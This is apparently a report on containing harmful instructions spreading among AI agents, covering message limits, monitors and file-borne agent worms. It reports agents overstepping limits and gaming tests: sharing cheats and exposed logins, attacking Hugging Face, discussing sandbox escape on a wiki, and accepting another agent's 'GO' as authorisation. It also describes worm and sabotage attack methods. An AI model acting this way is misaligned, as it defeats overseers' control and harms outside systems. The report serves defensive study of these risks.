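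With one harmful request in 1,000, such a filter would flag about four sound requests and 0.83 harmful ones. A person who reviewed only those would use their attention far better, because they would see about five requests instead of 1,000, and about one in six would be harmful. But the filter would miss 17 percent of harmful requests, so the person would have to refuse 90 percent of the harmful requests it flags to bring c above 0.75. As a group, the people in Yan's test who had automatic screening refused only about half, even though none of them had to deal with fatigue from hundreds of prompts.

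Auto mode avoids this by blocking flagged actions first. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The filter blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. That rate would reduce an R of 4 to 0.44 if the filter's misses were independent, which is unlikely for copies of one self-replicating prompt.

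Having a person read every prompt would have helped very little in that study. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the filter allowed, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A user working on a real project might catch more, because they would know what they had agreed to. In most of the early version's misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

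### Whether confirmation is a ritual or a last check

Critics of human confirmation argue that it mostly gives the appearance of control. Mitchell and colleagues say that current agents weaken the skills their supervisors need, because people who rarely do the work themselves become less able to judge it. Yan's study partly supports the critics, since participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs even though they blocked much less with one of them.

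Defenders of human confirmation reply that the worst results come from routine prompts, and that people review better when decisions are few and clearly important. They can point to the 39 percent of plans that users reject and the 79 percent of people who refused the public post. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite its results in favour of automatic checks. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams.

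Mitchell and colleagues' argument also applies to these rare decisions. Someone who approves one large action a month may know little about the work behind it and may have forgotten what a bad request looks like. Nobody has tested reviewers under those conditions, so the case for a final check rests on short experiments and the reasonable assumption that a person with only one request to read will read it.

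Human review is useful for a large one-step action even when the reviewer is mediocre. If a reviewer has only a 50 percent chance of spotting the wrong price notice, a few minutes of review will spare 1,000 of the 2,000 customers on average. Spread through a chain of messages is harder to stop this way, because reviewing many small messages would recreate the conditions in which Anthropic's testers caught the least.

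Rate limits and recipient caps therefore have to prevent most of the chain spread. If they reduce R from 4 to 1.1, reviewers need to stop only about one harmful message in ten to bring R below 1. Catching even 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, would reduce R to 0.95, although an outbreak would still reach 20 agents on average.

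## What the limits cost in useful work, and how to set them

Limits strict enough to prevent most chain spread also stop legitimate work. For this reason, Microsoft in January 2026 dropped a planned limit of 2,000 outside recipients per Exchange Online mailbox in any 24 hours, which is 100 times the daily limit of 20 in the wrong price notice example. Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) attributes the decision to "significant operational challenges" that customers had reported.

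Few mailboxes would have reached the limit, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026), but some of those that did would have been sending messages that businesses relied on. One reader's organisation sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days each year, which would have taken a single mailbox 19 days under the limit. Microsoft sold a separate service for bulk email, but people without technical skills found it hard to set up.

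### Costs by type of limit

| Limit | Main cost | Work most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Urgent messages arrive late | Outage notices and product recalls |
| Limit on new recipients | Agents cannot contact enough strangers | Recruitment and sales |
| Recipient cap | Bulk messages fail or need splitting | Renewal notices and company announcements |
| Hop limit | Long chains of delegation end early | Large coding teams |
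| Confirmation gate | Reviewers spend time, and work waits for them | Anything that runs overnight |

An outage notice is the hardest case because it has to reach everyone at once. Under a limit of 20 new recipients a day, sending it would take 100 days. A recruiting agent has more time, but its job is to write to strangers every day.

Some limits stop good messages along with bad ones. In *Designing Send Limits for AI Agents*, a post first published by Nylas, Muhammad explains that when Nylas pauses an account for too many bounces or spam reports, the pause lasts until the customer has shown support staff what it fixed. Until then, the account can't send any mail, even urgent mail.

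Restricting what an agent can see can also lead to worse decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one organisation's account of a year of using internal agents, in which agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. This is a single self-report, but it supports letting agents read freely and limiting what they send, change and delete.

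Users may also switch off a limit that interrupts them too often, as many Claude Code users have done with approval prompts. The limit then no longer protects recipients, so a looser one that users leave on can prevent more harm.

### What defences cost in cooperation

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how defences against instructions that spread between agents affect cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message designed to make the team sabotage the lab. They compared four defences, two versions of written safety instructions and two of "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. The active version of each also encouraged agents to warn the others.

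To measure cooperation, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

| Defence | Simulations without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the lab safer, but agents then refused 39 to 48 percent of harmless requests. The vaccines did not increase refusals on average, but results varied widely by model. Active instructions cut the acceptance rate of one version of GPT-4o from 91.7 to 16.7 percent, while the passive vaccine did not protect GPT-4o mini.

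Newer models have replaced all five that the study used, and accepting unusual requests is only a rough measure of teamwork. The defences also worked by making agents more suspicious, which a recipient cap does not do. An agent limited to ten recipients still accepts an unusual request from a colleague, but the cap restricts large mailings.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which GPT-5.4 agents fixed several bugs in the same software project. One agent had secret instructions to insert security flaws. A smaller model scored each action for risk and blocked any that scored above a threshold.

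| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Wrong blocks in 50 harmless tasks | Bugs fixed in harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 0 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 59.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 52.0% |

The differences in the last column are small enough that they could be due to chance. At the strictest setting, the monitor wrongly blocked something in 28 percent of harmless tasks, but the agents tried another approach and usually lost little. Coding tasks often allow another approach, but an agent that cannot send a customer an urgent notice may not have one. A harness that suspends agents for retrying after a refusal would make each wrong block more disruptive.

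Another defence had a model summarise everything the agents read, so that planted instructions would not reach them directly. It only reduced the attack success rate to 48 percent, and it lowered the share of bugs fixed by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out useful details. None of the defences measurably reduced attacks by two agents working together, because each agent's actions looked harmless separately.

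*Kairos* (2026) reports that a defence outside the model can block most attacks with little loss of useful work. The defence it describes enforces rules where an agent's actions reach other systems. On a benchmark that includes banking and office tasks, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. Agents completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks with it and 82.7 percent without it. Two rival defences also reduced attacks, but agents using them completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. On more open-ended work, Kairos had little effect on task completion except during attacks, when agents completed 37.1 percent of tasks with it and 55.5 percent without it.

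Stopping an outbreak can also block useful work. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested different responses in a smart home where a faulty schedule entry had already reached an assistant that controlled a lamp. With no response, the assistant sent 13 wrong lamp commands after the alert. Blocking the source of the entry stopped none of them. Blocking every device command stopped all 13, but it also stopped all ten commands from a separate agent that had never read the schedule.

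Airlock records which agents have read what, so it could stop the 13 wrong commands and let the other ten through. Across the main tests, it preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that stopped every faulty action. It needs an accurate alert to start from, and all messages and actions have to pass through its software.

### How many contacts a team needs

Limiting an agent's contacts can make a team less accurate, because agents catch mistakes by comparing answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated when a team can have enough contacts for accuracy but too few for an outbreak. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65 percent of the time alone, and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. Each agent needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90 percent of the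 time.

An affected agent exposes each neighbour to its error 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. With k neighbours, lifetime contacts d are therefore 0.12 × k, and

R = q × 0.12 × k

If the adoption probability q is one third, R stays below 1 with up to 24 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 satisfies both requirements. If q is two thirds, R is 1.28 even with 16 neighbours, so no number satisfies both.

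The conflict arises because each extra neighbour adds messages. If each agent instead has a fixed total to divide among its neighbours, R is q multiplied by that total, however many neighbours there are. This is a reason to cap an agent's total messages rather than restrict which other agents it can reach. But Niu and colleagues did not test whether a few messages per neighbour are enough for good answers. They also assumed that agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so extra neighbours would help less in practice.

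*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) tested very strict caps on contacts. Six agents answered exam questions over four rounds, and two to four of them began giving wrong answers partway through. When each agent could send to and receive from only one or two others, accuracy changed by −2.2 to +5.9 percentage points compared with no cap. The largest gain came when four of the six agents were unreliable.

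Those caps probably did so little harm because software trained on the questions chose which agents should message each other. A plain cap would cut useful and harmful contacts alike. Exam questions also need less coordination than a large coding project, where an agent may have to tell many others about a change.

### Setting a limit from logs

An operator can estimate the cost of a limit before switching it on by replaying past activity:

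1. Collect logs for each kind of agent, with mailing lists expanded so that the counts reflect actual readers.
2. Find the normal distribution of readers per message, and of new recipients per hour, day and week. Averages are no use here, because the limit affects only the largest values.
3. Decide how many false alarms reviewers can handle, then pick the strictest cut-off that stays within that number.
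4. Replay the logs and look at the messages the limit would have held.
5. Calculate the most that a faulty agent could still do without exceeding the limit.

*Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behaviour* gives an idea of the false alarms to expect, although it concerns computer viruses. Its tests used real email from 15 people with simulated viral messages mixed in. The software looked at sending rates and each person's usual groups of recipients. It caught close to 99 percent of the viral messages and wrongly flagged 0.38 percent of normal messages with attachments. At that rate, 40,000 such normal messages a day would produce 152 false alarms.

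Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each send 40 messages a day, or 40,000 in all, and a person must approve any message that exceeds the recipient cap. The shares in the table are illustrative.

| Recipient cap | Messages above it | Approvals a day | Time at 30 seconds each | Readers one agent can reach in 40 messages without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 1,600 | 13.3 hours | 200 |
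| 10 | 2% | 800 | 6.7 hours | 400 |
| 25 | 0.5% | 200 | 1.7 hours | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 40 | 20 minutes | 4,000 |

Raising the cap from 10 to 25 saves five hours of review a day. It may save more, since 30 seconds is short for a careful check. At two minutes each, 800 approvals would take almost 27 hours. One person could not review that many attentively anyway, because approval fatigue sets in quickly.

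The last column shows why the operator needs another limit. Even with a cap of five, an agent sending its usual 40 messages can reach 200 readers. If all 200 are agents and 5 percent adopt what they receive, R is 10. Tightening the cap further would add hours of review without bringing R below 1.

A weekly allowance of new recipients works better. If 99 percent of agents in the logs contact no more than 15 new recipients a week, an allowance of 15 would affect about ten of the 1,000 agents. A faulty agent that nobody noticed for a week would have an R of 0.75, if the harness also limited messages to familiar agents. At the high adoption probability of 69 percent, no practical allowance would keep R below 1.

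An approval rule that delays few messages overall can still delay many from one group of agents. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for agents, recommends fixing the false-alarm rate before choosing a threshold, but warns that an acceptable overall rate may still be too high for some groups. In the example, 200 approvals a day is only 0.5 percent of messages. But if 150 of them come from ten recruiting agents, those agents have to wait for approval on more than a third of their messages and need their own limit.

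Logs also miss rare events. Two weeks of records would probably not include the annual renewal notices, so the operator has to ask each team about its busiest days. Logs may also contain faults that nobody noticed. Muhammad suggests a daily quota of about twice the previous week's peak, which is easy to calculate and leaves room for growth. But if the peak was a runaway mailing, the quota would allow one twice as large. Even a normal peak of 30 messages gives a quota of 60, which is enough for an R of 3 at 5 percent adoption, so the worst-case check is still necessary.

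### Designs that interrupt less work

**Separate limits for internal and external messages.** Microsoft's cancelled limit, announced in *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024), would have allowed each mailbox 10,000 recipients a day, of whom at most 2,000 could be outside the organisation. A lower external limit makes sense because strangers are more likely to object to unwanted mail, and an organisation can correct an internal mistake more easily. But the generous internal limit should apply only to messages to staff, because messages to other agents need the lower cap described earlier.

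**Limits that rise with a good record.** In September 2026, Exchange Online began phasing in lower quotas for new customers. Under Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), an organisation gets 10 percent of its normal quota for the first 30 days and 25 percent until day 60. The normal daily quota of outside recipients for an organisation with only paid licences is

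500 × licences^0.7 + 9,500

With 1,000 licences, that is about 72,400 recipients a day, or 7,240 a day in the first month. The lower starting limit slows spammers who open new accounts, but it would still let an agent send the wrong price notice to all 2,000 customers. The quota also rises with age, whether or not the organisation has behaved well. An operator could instead raise an agent's limits only after reviewing its actual messages, and lower them again after changing its model, instructions or tools, because its past messages may no longer be a good guide to its behaviour.

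**Pre-approved lists.** Nylas recommends letting an agent write only to approved domains and says most agents need just one or two. It acknowledges this would block valid messages from a sales agent, which should instead have a volume limit and human approval. For outage notices, the operator can approve the recipient list and most of the wording in advance, leaving the agent to fill in only the affected service and the time. A false outage notice could still reach every customer, but the agent could not use the exception to send anything else.

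A list of domains does not stop an agent from choosing the wrong person at the right company, as happened with the message meant for Karen. Nylas therefore advises customers to spend at least 14 days recording what an agent would send, and to check the recipients by hand, before letting it send anything. For one agent writing 40 messages a day, that means checking 560 messages, which takes almost five hours. Even if all 560 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 190.

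**Staged sends.** The agent sends a mailing to a small first batch, and the harness holds the rest while someone checks for complaints and bounces. If the notice with the wrong price goes to 20 customers first, only those 20 need a correction. But the batch must be large enough to reveal the mistake. If one customer in ten would report the wrong price during the pause, a batch of 20 has an 88 percent chance of producing a report. If only one in 100 would, the chance falls to 18 percent, and the batch would need about 230 customers to reach 90 percent.

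Amazon made a similar change to a bulk action after its S3 storage service failed in February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised employee following an established procedure meant to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly and removed too many. S3 took more than four hours to recover fully, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed.

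Amazon then slowed the removal tool and made it refuse any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. Both safeguards could be applied to an agent's deletions. At ten files a minute, deleting a folder of 4,000 files would take almost seven hours, which gives people time to notice. A rule that at least 90 percent of the folder must remain would stop the deletion after 400 files even if nobody noticed. This rule would also cause little delay in ordinary work, because small deletions never reach the minimum. The S3 failure is a useful parallel, but it doesn't test these limits on agents, because a person made the mistake and Amazon gave no figures on how the changes affected routine work.

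**Temporary exceptions.** Sending the annual renewal notices requires a limit of 7,600 recipients a day for five days. A temporary exception can raise the sender's limit for only that mailing and recipient list, then expire automatically after the five days. A permanent increase would leave the limit that high for the other 51 weeks. A person still has to approve the exception, but only once a year, so the reviewer can spend an hour on it.

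### Strict defaults or each user's choice

The main argument for strict defaults is that limits protect people other than those who choose them, as Muhammad points out for email agents. An agent's owner gains from sending more messages and suffers little from the unwanted ones. Owners of single machines similarly had little reason to install HP's virus throttle. Many users also never turn on optional protection, such as the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm.

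Supporters of customer choice reply that a provider cannot know what each customer's work requires. Microsoft's limit would have affected few mailboxes, but it was too low for some of the most important ones. A default that blocks such work also encourages people to look for ways around it, such as moving the agent to a service with no limits.

Existing products differ in how much control they give customers over limits. According to Muhammad, Nylas lets customers set a lower limit than their plan allows but not a higher one. That protects recipients only if the plan's own limit is low, and the paid plans have no daily cap by default. Sluice, which screens agents' email, turns its limits on by default, according to Sluice's *Rate Limiting*. New customers start at 20 emails an hour, and the limit rises to 100 after a week. Users can change these numbers or have Sluice log a warning and still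 send emails that exceed the limit.

Like most services' quotas, Sluice's defaults are too loose to contain an outbreak. At 5 percent adoption, even 20 emails an hour could bring R to 1 within the first hour. The defaults do suit Sluice's stated purpose of stopping runaway loops and protecting a sender's reputation.

A firm outer limit can also give users more freedom. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that tighter containment makes agents less capable, but OpenAI can offer a fully automatic mode in its coding agent because a sandbox limits the damage. The same reasoning applies to messages. If an agent needs approval to contact more than 15 new recipients a week, its owner can safely skip most confirmation prompts below that number.

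Strict default limits are therefore most justified for messages to strangers and to other agents, where people outside the owner's control bear the harm or can pass it on. Owners should be able to lower those limits on their own, but raising them should require a named person, a reason and an end date. There is little reason to override the owner's choice for drafts and files that only the owner reads.

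## Spread through files, shared boards and systems that no limit covers

Limits on messages or recipients do not apply when an agent saves a file to a shared folder, because the agent sends no message. Any number of agents may open the file, some of them months later, but the harness counts only one write however many read it.

Suppose an affected agent adds a false claim to a page of instructions that 40 other agents read once a week. If each reading has an independent 5 percent chance of making the reader adopt the claim, that single edit affects two agents on average in the first week and about 16 within ten weeks. The earlier calculations assumed that an affected agent's contacts end when someone removes the agent, but contacts through a file continue until someone corrects or deletes the file, even if the agent that wrote it has been reset.

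### Assistants that share only files

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, the source of the 0.69 adoption probability used earlier, tested this kind of spread. Each simulated assistant worked for one person, had a private memory and could not message the others. People asked their assistants to read, write or edit ordinary files, then passed the files on. The researchers planted text in one file. To spread, the text had to enter an assistant's memory, reappear in a later, unrelated file, and enter the memory of another assistant that read that file.

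The 36 test settings included customer support, healthcare offices and social gatherings. Each had 3 to 12 assistants and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. The researchers ran every setting twice with each of four models, using OpenClaw and its default memory file. They had developed the planted text for each model in 12 other settings, so the results show what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

The main attack used an outside service that the attacker ran. Infected assistants sent their new files to the service, which returned them with a fresh copy of the planted text so that the text didn't degrade. This also gave the attacker the files. Depending on the model, between 96 and 100 percent of infected assistants sent at least one.

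| Model | Adoption after reading an infected file | Assistants that adopted the planted goal | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Assistants affected in the 30-agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The main limit on the spread was a shortage of infected files. Depending on the model, only 18 to 55 percent of the files that uninfected assistants opened carried the planted goal. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated the goal in about 85 percent of the files they wrote after infection, and the other two models did so about half as often. Infected assistants kept the goal in their memories with no measurable loss for as long as the researchers followed it, up to 15 time steps.

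The larger runs had 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three planted files. The researchers tested three such settings, running each once per model. The longest chain was eight hops. As mentioned earlier, R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early in these runs, but 53 percent of infected assistants infected no one. The most infectious 20 percent caused 69 percent of all transmissions.

In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to infect made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. A rate limit on the file's author would have made no difference, because the author only had to write the file once.

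An infected file also remained in place after an assistant resisted it. In another run, one assistant read a planted file without adopting the goal, but three others later read the same file and adopted it. Those three and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of 28 infections. Outbreaks could also pause and resume. One line of infections stopped for 23 time steps and then reached five more assistants, because the infected files were still in use. An operator who sees no new cases for a while can't assume the outbreak is over.

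The attack was much weaker without the outside service. The researchers tried this version on a fifth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where one planted file infected 21 percent of assistants and reached a second hop in 30 percent of runs. The chain broke mainly because infected assistants left the text out of the files they wrote, omitting it from 32 percent of files at the first hop and about 65 percent at the next two. The researchers put little effort into improving this version, so a determined attacker might do better.

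Harmful goals, such as weakening a security control, also spread less than the mix of goals in the main test, many of which were harmless preferences. The share of assistants affected fell from 38 to 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 98 to 91 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The attack cost more to develop against a more resistant model. Finding text that worked took 109 trial runs and $1.71 in model fees for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 4,002 runs and $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even $199 would not deter a serious attacker. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 because of the cost, before it met their standard for success.

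### The message board behind the Hugging Face incident

In 2026, agents at OpenAI began to spread information through shared files with no attacker involved. During training and testing, OpenAI ran many agents in separate sandboxes, and most of the agents were supposed to work alone. The sandboxes shared a store of software packages so that the agents could install programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message there to May 12, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others for it. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents didn't need to break in to post these notes, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write to the store.

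In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and tightened access, and the rebuild erased the messages. By July 8, agents had found another way to leave messages there. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of this activity while the first board existed, and thinks the training may have reinforced the habit of leaving messages. Clearing an infected file may therefore not be enough if the agents that used it have learned to make another.

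METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours of its first message. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to read the agents' messages and reasoning.

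The agents were taking a test of hacking skill that included some impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. At first the agents mostly asked one another for help. Later they mainly shared ways to cheat, along with tools, research notes and login details they had found exposed on the internet. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly to learn how the test was scored.

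Those 700 are 58 percent of the 1,200 agents that used the board, but this isn't an adoption probability, because the 1,200 had already chosen to take part and many were not using the board when the attack took place. Some agents read the messages and left. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A harness that accepts approval only from a signed-in person would not have accepted that message.

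The board also had a hub, an agent that by METR's estimate sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Other agents split up its assignments and passed them on, so that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A recipient cap would not have limited who could read that agent's posts, since every post was open to any agent that found the board.

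### Posts on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents had also used someone else's website. DSEWiki is a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the agents' posts from the wiki's edit history. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways around their sandbox restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards.

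In Willison's timeline, the posts begin on May 24. A moderator cleaned up the first ones on June 2, but from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They responded to the moderator's page deletions by making backup copies. The activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but it resumed briefly in early July.

Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers later found that agents had reached 12 more websites. The researchers believe these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web. Blocking unauthorised internet access would therefore not have stopped them. An agent with permission to browse can write on any page that accepts edits, unless its harness treats writing differently from reading.

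### Which limits could have applied

| Limit | OpenAI's package store | DSEWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on each agent | Would have slowed the board, but one post could still reach every reader | Little effect, since each name made about five posts on average |
| Limit on total writes | Could have raised an alarm before the store crashed | Could have raised an alarm on the first busy day |
| Recipient cap | No recipients to count | No recipients to count |
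| Hop limit | No count to follow, because agents read posts and wrote new ones | No count to follow, for the same reason |
| Confirmation gate | Could have held the use of login details found online, but people could not have read 70,000 posts | Could have held the first edit to an outside site |
| Ban on writing | Would have prevented the board if the store had enforced it fully | Would have prevented the posts |

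The limit on total writes looks most useful as an alarm. At the average pace of the busiest week, the agents would have reached a limit of 50 edits a day on DSEWiki in about 40 minutes. A wiki with two edits a year could have set that limit without inconveniencing its users, but nobody looks after a dormant site closely enough to set one.

Banning writes to the package store would have disrupted work even less, because an agent that only installs software has no reason to write there. Enforcing the ban was harder. OpenAI removed the shared login from new sandboxes and restricted the requests agents could make, but the agents still found a way to post.

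Someone also has to act on an alarm. An internal team saw message-board activity in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

The tests also ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and harness could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. According to the technical report, its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These tests were done in hindsight, but they suggest that the existing controls would have reduced the adoption probability substantially, even though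 none of them tracks the number of readers.

### Unintended paths between test runs

OpenAI's agents could find one another because separate tasks shared a service. Wu and colleagues, whose epidemic model supplied the formula for R, checked whether public test systems have similar connections between tasks. They examined 14 ways of running agent tests, using code from 15 public repositories, and tested selected mechanisms in five experiments on their own machines.

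The clearest path was in mini-SWE-agent, a tool for testing coding agents that by default placed separate test runs on the same internal network. Wu and colleagues started a small service in one run and read three new pieces of text from another, using only the tool's ordinary way of executing commands. When they disabled the receiving run's network, the transfer failed, but the run could still execute commands locally.

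Other systems separated their runs better. Harbor gave each run its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed. Inspect turns off the network by default. But in some browser tests, separate agents use the same website and the same account, so one agent could leave text that another reads, even days later. Wu and colleagues found this possibility by reading the code and did not test it. They showed that two attempts at the same task in SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, could overwrite each other's files during scoring.

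The audit shows that paths exist, but not that agents use them. Wu and colleagues supplied the address for the transfer themselves, and no language model took part. They also did not estimate how common such paths are. At OpenAI, though, agents found a path without help. METR explains that the agents first noticed one another through traces of package installations in the shared store.

The audit's practical lesson for operators is to test whether separate tasks can reach each other instead of assuming they are isolated. An operator can place a harmless marker in one run and check whether any other run can read it. The test has to cover shared accounts, caches and folders as well as the network, and it has to continue after the first run ends, because a later run can read a file the first one left behind.

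### Who can enforce a limit across owners

Suppose a supplier's agent writes a report and uploads it to a file-sharing service, where agents from 30 customers read it. The supplier's harness counts one upload, and each customer's harness counts one file opened. Only the file-sharing service can count all 30 readers, and it may not be able to tell agents from people. If a customer downloads the report and emails it to someone else, the service cannot track that copy.

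| Who sets the limit | What it can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | Everything its own agents read, write and store | Other owners' agents |
| A file service or website | Readers of each file, and edits by account or in total | Copies kept elsewhere |
| A model provider | All sessions that use its models | Agents that run other companies' models or open-weight ones |
| A network or cloud company | Traffic from machines it hosts or connects | Machines elsewhere, and the meaning of encrypted traffic |

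Of these four, a model provider can see the most, because it can compare sessions across thousands of customers. It can also stop all those sessions at once. If agents at 50 unrelated customers were reading files that contained the same planted text, the provider could notice the pattern even though none of the customers would. This requires inspecting customers' content, which many of them would not accept.

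Screening the files a company's agents write mainly protects others, as HP's virus throttle did. Screening the files they read protects the company's own agents, so companies are more likely to adopt this second check without regulation.

None of this restrains a worm that carries its own model. Morris II, AgentWorm and the planted files in *Share-Borne AI Virus* all need the victim to run an agent, and the victim's harness can limit what that agent does. A worm could instead break into ordinary computers and install an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model would then plan the next break-in from the compromised computer.

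Such a worm has no account that a provider can suspend, no quota and no bill. Its creator writes the harness and has no reason to include a rate limit or a confirmation step. Stopping one copy leaves the others running. The worm needs machines powerful enough to run its model, which limits where it can spread, but that requirement will loosen as small models improve.

The remaining limits are on the victim's side and in the network between machines. A throttle on a network gateway can still slow an infected machine's new connections if the worm cannot take over the gateway. Fixing the security flaws that let the worm in also lowers R, because fewer attempts succeed.

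OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of cooperating agents, and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies. Its technical report recommends several independent controls, since agents that search constantly are likely to find any control that is misconfigured.

### Defences that don't depend on counting messages

Separating networks prevents contact between agents, so it works regardless of what they read or how they interpret it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began placing high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. If agents break through one layer, the other should still contain them. Separation suits tests, where agents don't need to contact each other, but it is of little use for assistants whose owners want to exchange files.

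Shared services are the usual weak point, as the package store was. An operator can give each agent its own copy of the store, or provide a read-only copy. Either option takes more storage and maintenance than a single shared service, but prevents agents from using the store as a message board.

A list of approved destinations would have blocked the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because infected assistants could not have reached the attacker's service. The attacker would have had to rely on the version of the attack that didn't use the service, which spread much less. OpenClaw lets agents contact any public website by default. The operator must also check what the approved services can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but the package store did, and the agents used it to reach the internet.

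An approved list is restrictive for agents that research on the open web, because nobody can list every useful page beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to let them read widely but write or upload only to approved sites, with a person confirming any new one. This would have covered the edits to DSEWiki. A gateway still has to inspect the requests, because even a request for a page can carry information out.

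Screening files is harder, because an organisation may have millions of them. The uneven spread in the 30-agent runs suggests starting with the files that most agents read. If screening had stopped every transmission from the top 20 percent of spreaders, early R would have fallen from an average of 1.66 to roughly 0.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, where the spread was more even, early R would have fallen from 1.32 to about 0.7.

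These are best cases, since nobody knows in advance which assistants will spread the most. The number of readers is a good clue, though, because the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. A file service could recheck a file each time its number of agent readers passes a threshold such as five, 20 or 100. It could also block new readers until the check finishes, as in a staged send. No study has tested this on agents.

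Checking what an agent stores in memory catches the planted text one step later. The researchers tried an inexpensive classifier that examines an assistant's memories for planted instructions. It flagged all 104 infected sets of memories in the main test and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also flagged all 24 sets that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's rule to confirm the total before ordering. When the classifier instead checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it wrongly flagged only four of those 24 sets and still caught all the main attacks and 11 of 12 differently styled ones.

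Nobody had designed those attacks to get past the classifier, so it would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about it. The classifier also missed four of five false beliefs that had no instruction attached. The AI Village's claims about Heifer also had no instruction telling an agent to copy them. To catch such claims, the harness would have to store the source of each memory and treat statements from other agents as unconfirmed.

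Once a planted file has spread, the operator has to quarantine files as well as agents. The file has to be blocked before every assistant that read it is reset, because otherwise they may read it again and relapse. Logs of which assistants read which files make tracing the infection much quicker. When the researchers traced infections in the 30-agent runs using reading logs and infection times, 23 of the 24 links they could check led to an infected file.

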